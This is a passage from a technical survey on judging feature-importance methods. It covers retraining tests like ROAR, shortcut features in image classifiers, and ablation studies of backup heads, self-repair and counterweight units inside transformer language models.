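By the data processing inequality, blurring a map of importance scores can't add information about the model, and neither can any other processing that uses only the map. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps from several methods and ran ROAR again. The results still improved in 76 of 81 comparisons.

Their proof that this can happen uses two coins. The label is the result of the first coin, and the second is irrelevant. Suppose a faulty model relies on the second coin. A faithful ranking puts that coin first, so ROAR removes it, and a new model predicts the label perfectly from the first coin. A ranking that always puts the first coin on top, whatever the model does, leaves the new model with only the irrelevant coin. ROAR scores the second ranking higher, although that ranking contains no information about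 the model.

In photographs, the shape of the removed area matters because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Song and colleagues compared removing scattered pixels from pictures of birds with removing a single rectangle, choosing both at random rather than by importance score.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scattered pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
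| Accuracy, one rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

When the removed pixels are scattered, almost every one has a neighbor left that can substitute for it, but removing a rectangle takes out those neighbors too. Across the scoring methods, the smoothness of the maps explained 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. ROAD had the same bias, and blurring improved its results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

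This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad in the original study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. Part of their advantage may come from removing neighbouring pixels together. A fairer baseline would remove random patches as smooth as those the method selects.

### Features that the original model never learned

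A feature that the original model hardly used can also become important after retraining. The clearest examples come from research on **shortcuts**, features that predict the label in the training data but not in other settings. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background matches the type of car in 95% of training images, and so does a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both fail to match in only 0.25% of images, so a model can classify most training images correctly without learning the shape of the car.

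Li and colleagues found that when a model could use two shortcuts, many methods for reducing reliance on one increased reliance on the other. They found a similar problem in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a watermark to every test image cut the accuracy of a standard classifier from 76.1% to 49.4%. The watermark is an alternative to shortcuts that researchers already knew about, such as background and texture.

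A later paper, *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), shows that this effect can occur even when the remaining features' weights don't change. It studies a linear model in which the shortcuts are independent of one another once the label is known. If a feature agrees with the label with probability ρ, logistic regression gives it a weight of log(ρ / (1 − ρ)). Neutralising a shortcut, by editing the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, reduces its weight to zero after retraining and leaves the other weights unchanged.

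Take a background that agrees with the label 95% of the time, a watermark that agrees 90% of the time, and the object itself, which agrees 80% of the time. Their strengths are 2.94, 2.20 and 1.39. Now consider images in which only the watermark misleads:

- With all three features in use, the total is 1.39 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.13, so the model is right.
- After the background is neutralised, the total is 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, so the model is wrong.

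The new model seems to depend more on the watermark, but the watermark's weight hasn't changed. Previously, the background outweighed the watermark in images where the two supported different predictions. Measuring importance by errors on such images would show an increase, while reading the weights would show none.

Retraining preserves the original ranking exactly in this setting. It didn't in the earlier examples because the features were correlated even among cases with the same outcome. In the Gaussian example, X₁ and X₂ were correlated in this way, and removing X₁ raised the importance of X₂ more than fifteenfold. eGFR and creatinine also tend to agree among patients with the same prognosis. When one feature in such a pair is removed, the retrained model can shift weight to the other. Correlation within each class is therefore a quick warning that retraining may reorder the scores.

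Alavi's experiments with photographs support the outvoting explanation. The photographs showed birds on land or water backgrounds, with a watermark as a second shortcut. Neutralising the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Neutralising the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. But accuracy on the hardest group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background neutralised, 85.8% with the watermark neutralised, and 98.2% with both neutralised.

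The weights in real networks may also shift. *MiMu* (2025) reports that a model trained on images with both background and watermark shortcuts relied less on the background than one trained with the background shortcut alone. If so, removing the watermark and retraining would make the background more important. The evidence is overall accuracy, which was between the results for the two single shortcuts and only indirectly measures how much the model used each one.

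A network may also fail to learn a feature at all while stronger ones are available. Alavi trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, that each matched the label 95% of the time. The network classified 99.2% of ordinary test images correctly, but none in the group where it did worst. Using the animals alone, a network could reach about 73% accuracy. When Alavi neutralised the shortcuts and retrained the whole network, accuracy on the worst group rose to 71.3%. Retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, because the earlier layers had never learned to represent the animals.

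No score computed on that first network could have shown how useful the animals would become. Masking all four shortcuts wouldn't have helped, because the network had little else to use. The bird classifier had already been trained on ImageNet, and retraining only its last layer brought accuracy on the worst group to 95.7%. Its secondary features were present from the start, but the last layer was underusing them. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that earlier layers mostly encode the shortcut while later ones lose the genuine features, so a feature can be present partway through a network and still have no effect on its output.

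Shortcuts can also make one another harder to detect. When the same images contained eight shortcuts, changing any one of them rarely changed the predicted class, because the others outweighed it. In three of five training runs, a search for changed predictions found none of the eight. Measuring changes in the raw class scores found all of them. If a model has many redundant features, an analyst should therefore check for changes in the raw class scores before concluding that the remaining features don't matter.

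### What a retrained model can say about the original

Retraining remains weak evidence about the original model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures a method's faithfulness for a type of model on a task, not for one particular trained model. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, similarly notes that retraining tests don't directly assess single predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still counts ROAR among the more defensible tests because it controls for inputs unlike the training data, though the computation it requires has limited it to small-scale use.

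If accuracy falls further than it does under random removal, Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that the original model used the removed features. But in the two-coin example, the faulty model ignored the coin whose removal caused the entire drop in accuracy. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original model may still have depended completely on the removed features.

Masking and retraining are more informative together. For example, after removing the dominant feature, an analyst can use both methods to reassess a feature that initially scored low.

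| Score after masking | Score after retraining | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The feature adds little without the dominant one |
| High | High | The original model could already use it as a backup |
| Low | High | The data contain the information, but the original model made little use of it |
| High | Low | The original model was reacting to a strange input, or the new one found something better |

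In the Gaussian example, X₂ falls between the second and third rows because masking X₁ raised X₂'s score slightly, while retraining raised it a lot.

Any of these patterns can arise by chance, because two training runs on the same data can give different models. For RoBERTa on bAbI-3, integrated gradients had a RACU score of −27.9%, but the 95% interval from five runs was −77% to −10%. Retraining several times with every feature present shows how much the ranking changes by chance, which an analyst needs to know before attributing a new order to the missing feature.

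## Evidence from ablating components inside language models

The clearest examples of backup features come from inside language models, where researchers ablate internal components and rescore the others without retraining. They can record how each remaining component's output changes, and keep chosen components' outputs fixed to test whether the change matters.

### Direct and total effects

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains **attention heads**, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and a larger set of neurons, which process each word separately. Every component adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model rescales this total and converts it into a raw score, or **logit**, for each possible next token. The **logit margin** is the logit of the right answer minus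 the logit of a particular wrong one.

Because the outputs add up, an analyst can calculate a component's **direct effect**, the amount its output contributes to a logit while everything else stays the same. Its **total effect** is the change in the logit when the analyst ablates it and lets later components change in response, so this is a leave-one-out score. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024) call this difference **self-repair** in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

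Researchers who ablate a component must replace its output with something, just as they must when they mask an input. They usually use zeros, the component's average output, or its output on an unrelated text, a method called resample ablation.

### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

Wang and colleagues described an early case in 2022 in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers traced this answer to a circuit of heads. Three of these heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the model still favoured the right name because eight backup name movers compensated. The circuit also has negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit.

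Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as which sport a named athlete plays. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect.

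The late neuron layers also changed, lowering the logit of the model's top choice less than they normally do. For ablations in the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The reduced suppression accounted for more of the compensation with depth, and for almost all of it by layer 23 of 32.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy models. In both, the output is x + f, and x normally equals the input u. In the erasure model, f = −x, so the output is always 0. In the self-repair model, f is 0 when x is intact and u when x is removed, so the output is always u. The total effect of x is zero in both models because f, a later component, cancels x in the first and replaces it in the second.

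Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside such narrow tasks by ablating single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, and the amount varied so much from token to token that they thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain it. On some tokens, ablating a head that supported the correct answer even raised that answer's logit.

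Part of the effect comes from the final rescaling step and not from any component. The model divides the running total by a factor S that grows with the total's size. Ablating a head often shrinks the total, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. The correct logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. As a rough estimate, Rushing and Nanda find that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rescaling multiplies the direct effects of all remaining components by the same number, so by itself it can change the sizes of those scores but not their order.

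Neurons that suppress an answer can change the importance ranking. Suppose a head adds x to a logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the neuron's contribution goes from −0.7x to zero. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often did much of this repair, but not the same few each time. For one head in the language model Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A recomputed ranking of neurons may therefore not carry over from one text to another.

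Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that self-repair will prevent researchers from finding important components. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair hides part of their effect. An analyst may still wrongly include or leave out borderline components. The problem can be worse on a narrow task, as with the name movers, where self-repair hides most of the effect of the strongest heads.

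### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues measured the name-completion circuit again, replacing each ablated head's output with zeros. With every head present, the logit margin averaged 2.57. The direct effects of the three name movers added up to 2.52, yet removing all three lowered the margin by only 0.28, to 2.29.

They also removed the heads in groups. Removing the eight backups alone caused a loss of 0.30, and removing them together with the name movers caused a loss of 1.30. Since removing the name movers alone accounts for 0.28 of that, removing the backups as well adds 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, more than three times the backups' original score as a group. The eleven heads' separate scores add up to a predicted loss of only 0.67 for removing them all.

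To find backups one at a time, Gong and colleagues score each head by how much its effect grows when the name movers are removed. They call the method **conditional co-ablation**. It has four steps:

1. Ablate head h alone and record the change v in the logit of every possible next token.
2. Summarise the change as E(v) = Σ pₖ(vₖ − v̄)², averaged over prompts. Here pₖ is the original probability of token k, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities.
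3. Ablate the name movers, then ablate h as well, and summarise the further change in the same way.
4. Subtract the first summary from the second.

Subtracting v̄ in the second step removes any shift that all the logits share, which doesn't affect the model's probabilities. The method doesn't need the right answer to each prompt, but the analyst has to say which components to remove first.

Gong and colleagues checked whether the eight known backups ranked near the top of the 141 remaining heads. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. AtP and GradDrop both estimate the effect of an ablation from gradients, and GradDrop adds a correction for distortions from self-repair.

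| Method | All heads present | Name movers removed | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| AtP | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The original rankings were only slightly better than guessing. The differences between the original and recomputed scores did much better whichever method produced them, so comparing scores before and after removal matters more than the details of Gong and colleagues' score. The recomputed rankings in the middle column did worse than the differences because they also rank heads highly if they mattered all along. That makes them less useful for finding backups, but it isn't an error. The recomputed scores are better than the differences for identifying which heads matter most after the name movers are removed.

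The AUROC of 0.941 also overstates how well conditional co-ablation identifies backups at the top of its ranking, where an analyst would look. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and about six were among the top 20. The original ablation scores put none of them in the top 20, partly because ablated heads' outputs were replaced with zeros. Using average outputs instead raised the AUROC from 0.603 to 0.753 for the original scores and from 0.941 to 0.974 for conditional co-ablation.

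Gong and colleagues ranked heads with every head present, by how closely the strength of each head's output rose and fell with that of the name movers. This score identified backups with an AUROC of 0.93, close to that of conditional co-ablation. Much of this success came from the backups' depth, as all eight are in the last three layers. Within those layers, the score's AUROC was 0.776, compared with 0.909 for conditional co-ablation. The result doesn't contradict their proof that some backups are undetectable in the complete model, because the proof covers scores computed for each component separately.

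The test is also slightly circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups partly by what changed after they removed the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the complete model to build another list, of five heads that attend to the right name but contribute little to the output. Conditional co-ablation identified these heads with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for the original ablation scores.

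### Whether the gain is specific and whether it matters

To check whether removing any three heads would disturb the model enough to reorder the rest, Gong and colleagues tried 5,000 random sets of three. They kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal reduced the margin and changed the model's output. When they removed these sets, the AUROC for the backups averaged 0.40, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The gain in the backups' scores is therefore specific to losing the name movers.

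The analyst doesn't have to identify the whole dominant group. Removing just one of the three name movers gave an AUROC of 0.94. Removing unrelated heads along with the name movers did more harm, lowering the AUROC to 0.92 with one extra head and to 0.74 with four.

Gong and colleagues also ruled out rescaling as the source of the signal. When they fixed the scaling factors at their original values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their gain, while the gains of other heads shrank. The AUROC rose to 0.983.

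A gain in score doesn't prove that the backups' response keeps the margin up. To test whether it does, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze other heads at their original outputs, so these heads still worked but couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and by 0.90 when they froze the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

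Freezing the eight heads ranked highest by GradDrop caused an even larger loss, 1.36, although none of them were known backups. The test therefore confirms that the selected heads' response matters, but a larger loss doesn't mean a method has found the backups more accurately.

The backups seem to be only part of the explanation. After the name movers were removed, the total direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The total for the other 133 heads, which had favored the wrong answer before the removal, rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39. About half of the compensation therefore came from heads not listed as backups.

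### Other circuits and models

Labels for backup heads exist only for this circuit, so Gong and colleagues tested other circuits by freezing heads one at a time and measuring how much each contributed to the repair. They tried four groups of primary heads in GPT-2 small, each with three kinds of prompt. Conditional co-ablation scores agreed with the measured repair more often than not in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the scores are a weak guide to how much each head repairs.

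They also tested eight other models on continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads, which specialise in this task, along with ten more heads chosen by each scoring method. The table shows the total damage divided by the damage when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Original single-ablation scores |
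|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 |

Gong and colleagues emphasise that conditional co-ablation beat random choice in all eight models, but the original scores did too. Conditional co-ablation averages 6.70 across the six model families, against 4.20 for the original scores. Without Qwen, the original scores lead by 4.41 to 3.55.

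This test measures total damage, so a head that was important from the start counts as much as a newly important one. It therefore comes close to testing whether a ranking predicts the effect of the next removal. By that standard, the original ranking often still performed well after the dominant heads were removed. The backup heads in the name-completion circuit may be unusually hard to detect before the main heads are removed.

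### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent backups are counterweights, whose contribution always depends on the strength of the dominant component's signal. Ablation changes that signal, so the counterweights' contributions change in proportion rather than switching on. An experiment that compares only "present" with "removed" can't distinguish a proportional response from a switch.

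They therefore vary the signal in steps. Their main task asks a model whether a statement is true or false, and each statement has a partner with the opposite answer. Let m be the average of the dominant component's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. Ahmad and colleagues set the activation to

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The **dose** λ is 1 when the component has its normal value, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has its partner's value. For example, if a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, m is 4 and Δ is −4. Setting the activation to 4 gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it instead of just removing it.

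At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure how much of the margin depends on a later unit r. They replace r's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed in a model with the corresponding dose, and record the loss. Their **affine law** is that this contribution follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what r contributes when the dominant component carries no signal, and γ is how strongly r's contribution depends on that signal. A counterweight has a negative γ, so its contribution rises as the signal falls, while a relay has a positive γ and loses importance as the signal falls.

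They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's ability to tell true from false and served as the dominant component. The candidates were 81 later units that promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie". Of these, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

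In Gemma-2-9B, one neuron's fitted contribution, averaged over true and false statements, rises steadily from about −0.9 at a dose of 1 to −0.2 at 0 and +0.5 at −1. An analyst who ranks units by the absolute size of their contributions would see this neuron become less important and then more important again, because its contribution changes sign.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested the name-completion circuit, using two of the three name movers as the dominant component. Ten other heads in the circuit are in later layers, where the signal can reach them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. A negative name mover had the steepest slope, −0.89, followed by a backup at −0.13. This fits Gong and colleagues' finding that about half of the compensation came from heads not listed as backups, although their paper didn't report how much each of those heads contributed.

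Two of the other three heads had slopes too small to detect. The third, another negative name mover, had a nonlinear response. It received much of the signal through the steepest head. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled that head along with the name movers, the response became linear, with a slope almost four times as steep. How far a score shifts can therefore depend on which other components are free to respond.

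The dose account could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. With resample ablation, the replacement value varies from run to run, and so does the dose. The dose varies even with mean ablation, which gave 40% of prompt pairs a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for one of the two name movers.

### Limits of the affine law

The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1, because responses level off outside that range. Ahmad and colleagues checked the lines at doses between the ones used to fit them, so the check shows that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight. A curve predicted the same points better, though the curvature was small.

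The proportion of units that follow the law may not apply to other units, because all the units tested in the four larger models had readable links to truth and falsehood. The test on the name-completion circuit covered only ten heads and depends partly on measurements from the unaltered model. Without those measurements, two of the seven heads no longer pass, and one head that the signal can't reach starts to pass.

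Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with almost no link to the signal in the complete model might become active only after an ablation, and that their results do not rule this out.

### A switch or a slope

The two accounts differ on how the remaining components' scores change, which affects whether an analyst can predict the change without doing the full removal.

The backup model, max(3x₁, 2x₂) + c·x₃, has a threshold. As x₁ falls from 1, the leave-one-out score of x₂ stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 2/3, then rises to 2 as x₁ falls to 0. The simplified model from the proof by Gong and colleagues, q + (1 − q)·b, has no threshold. With b equal to 1, the loss from removing b is 1 − q, which rises linearly as soon as q falls below 1. A backup's score can therefore be exactly zero in the complete model and still rise linearly, so the accounts conflict only if the score stays at zero until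 a threshold is reached.

Gong and colleagues scaled down the output of the three name movers in steps. The table shows how much of the margin was lost when they then ablated a single head, averaged over the heads in each group.

| Share of name-mover output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Loss from ablating a random head | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.014 | −0.019 | −0.023 |

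The backups' average score rises by 0.014 or 0.015 at every step, almost exactly a straight line. It also starts above zero, so the backups weren't fully dormant. Both facts favour the dose account. Extrapolating from the first step to full removal gives a score of 0.107, close to the measured 0.104. In the backup model, the same method would predict 0 instead of 2.

However, these are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so they could look linear even if each backup switched on at a different point. The freezing test doesn't settle the question either, because freezing a counterweight also keeps its contribution from rising.

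A better experiment would reduce the name movers' signal in small steps and measure each backup's score separately for each prompt. If a backup acts as a switch, its score would stay flat and then rise suddenly, while a counterweight's score would rise from the first step. The experiment should both scale down the heads' whole output, as Gong and colleagues did, and change only the part that distinguishes the two names, as Ahmad and colleagues did. If only the scaling produced a threshold, the backups would probably be reacting to an unusual internal state and not to the missing name.

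If the scores of most other components turn out to change linearly as a dominant component is weakened, an analyst could weaken it slightly, measure the changes and extrapolate to its complete removal. This would be useful when full ablation would push the model into states it never reaches in normal use. Extrapolation would fail for any component whose score responds with a threshold, so the analyst would still need to check a few scores by removing the dominant component completely.

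Ahmad and colleagues also tried to predict the slopes from the model's weights alone, by measuring how closely the dominant component's output matched what each later unit reads. In the four larger models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ. It can't show whether a score will rise or fall, and it correlated about as strongly with the units' original contributions, so it may add little to the original ranking.

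### Sparse autoencoder features

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use **sparse autoencoders**, which represent a layer's activity with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used one to divide a layer of GPT-2 small into 32,768 features. They trained two small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and scored the features with SHAP. They then changed individual features inside the language model and measured how this affected its likelihood of predicting "wonderful" rather than "awful".

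Even with every feature present, the scores only weakly predicted the measured effects. Across 116 frequently active features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the measured effect was 0.26 for one classifier and 0.28 for the other. SHAP and two gradient methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that a ranking of these features is correct, before or after features are removed.

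Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited the text. When they added an opinion phrase, SHAP scores identified the features whose activity had changed with an AUROC of 0.792. The AUROC was only 0.520, close to chance, when they deleted a review's only opinion word. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, and warn that a feature may carry the information even if an ablation has no effect.

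They also steered the model with groups of 5 to 65 top-ranked features by adding the features' combined direction to its internal activity. They compared the effect on sentiment with how much the steering harmed the model's general ability to predict text, but they didn't compare the joint effect with the features' separate effects. They also didn't remove the top features and rescore the others. Conditional co-ablation could do this, since it works with any component that adds its own output to the running total, but Gong and colleagues tested it mainly on attention heads.
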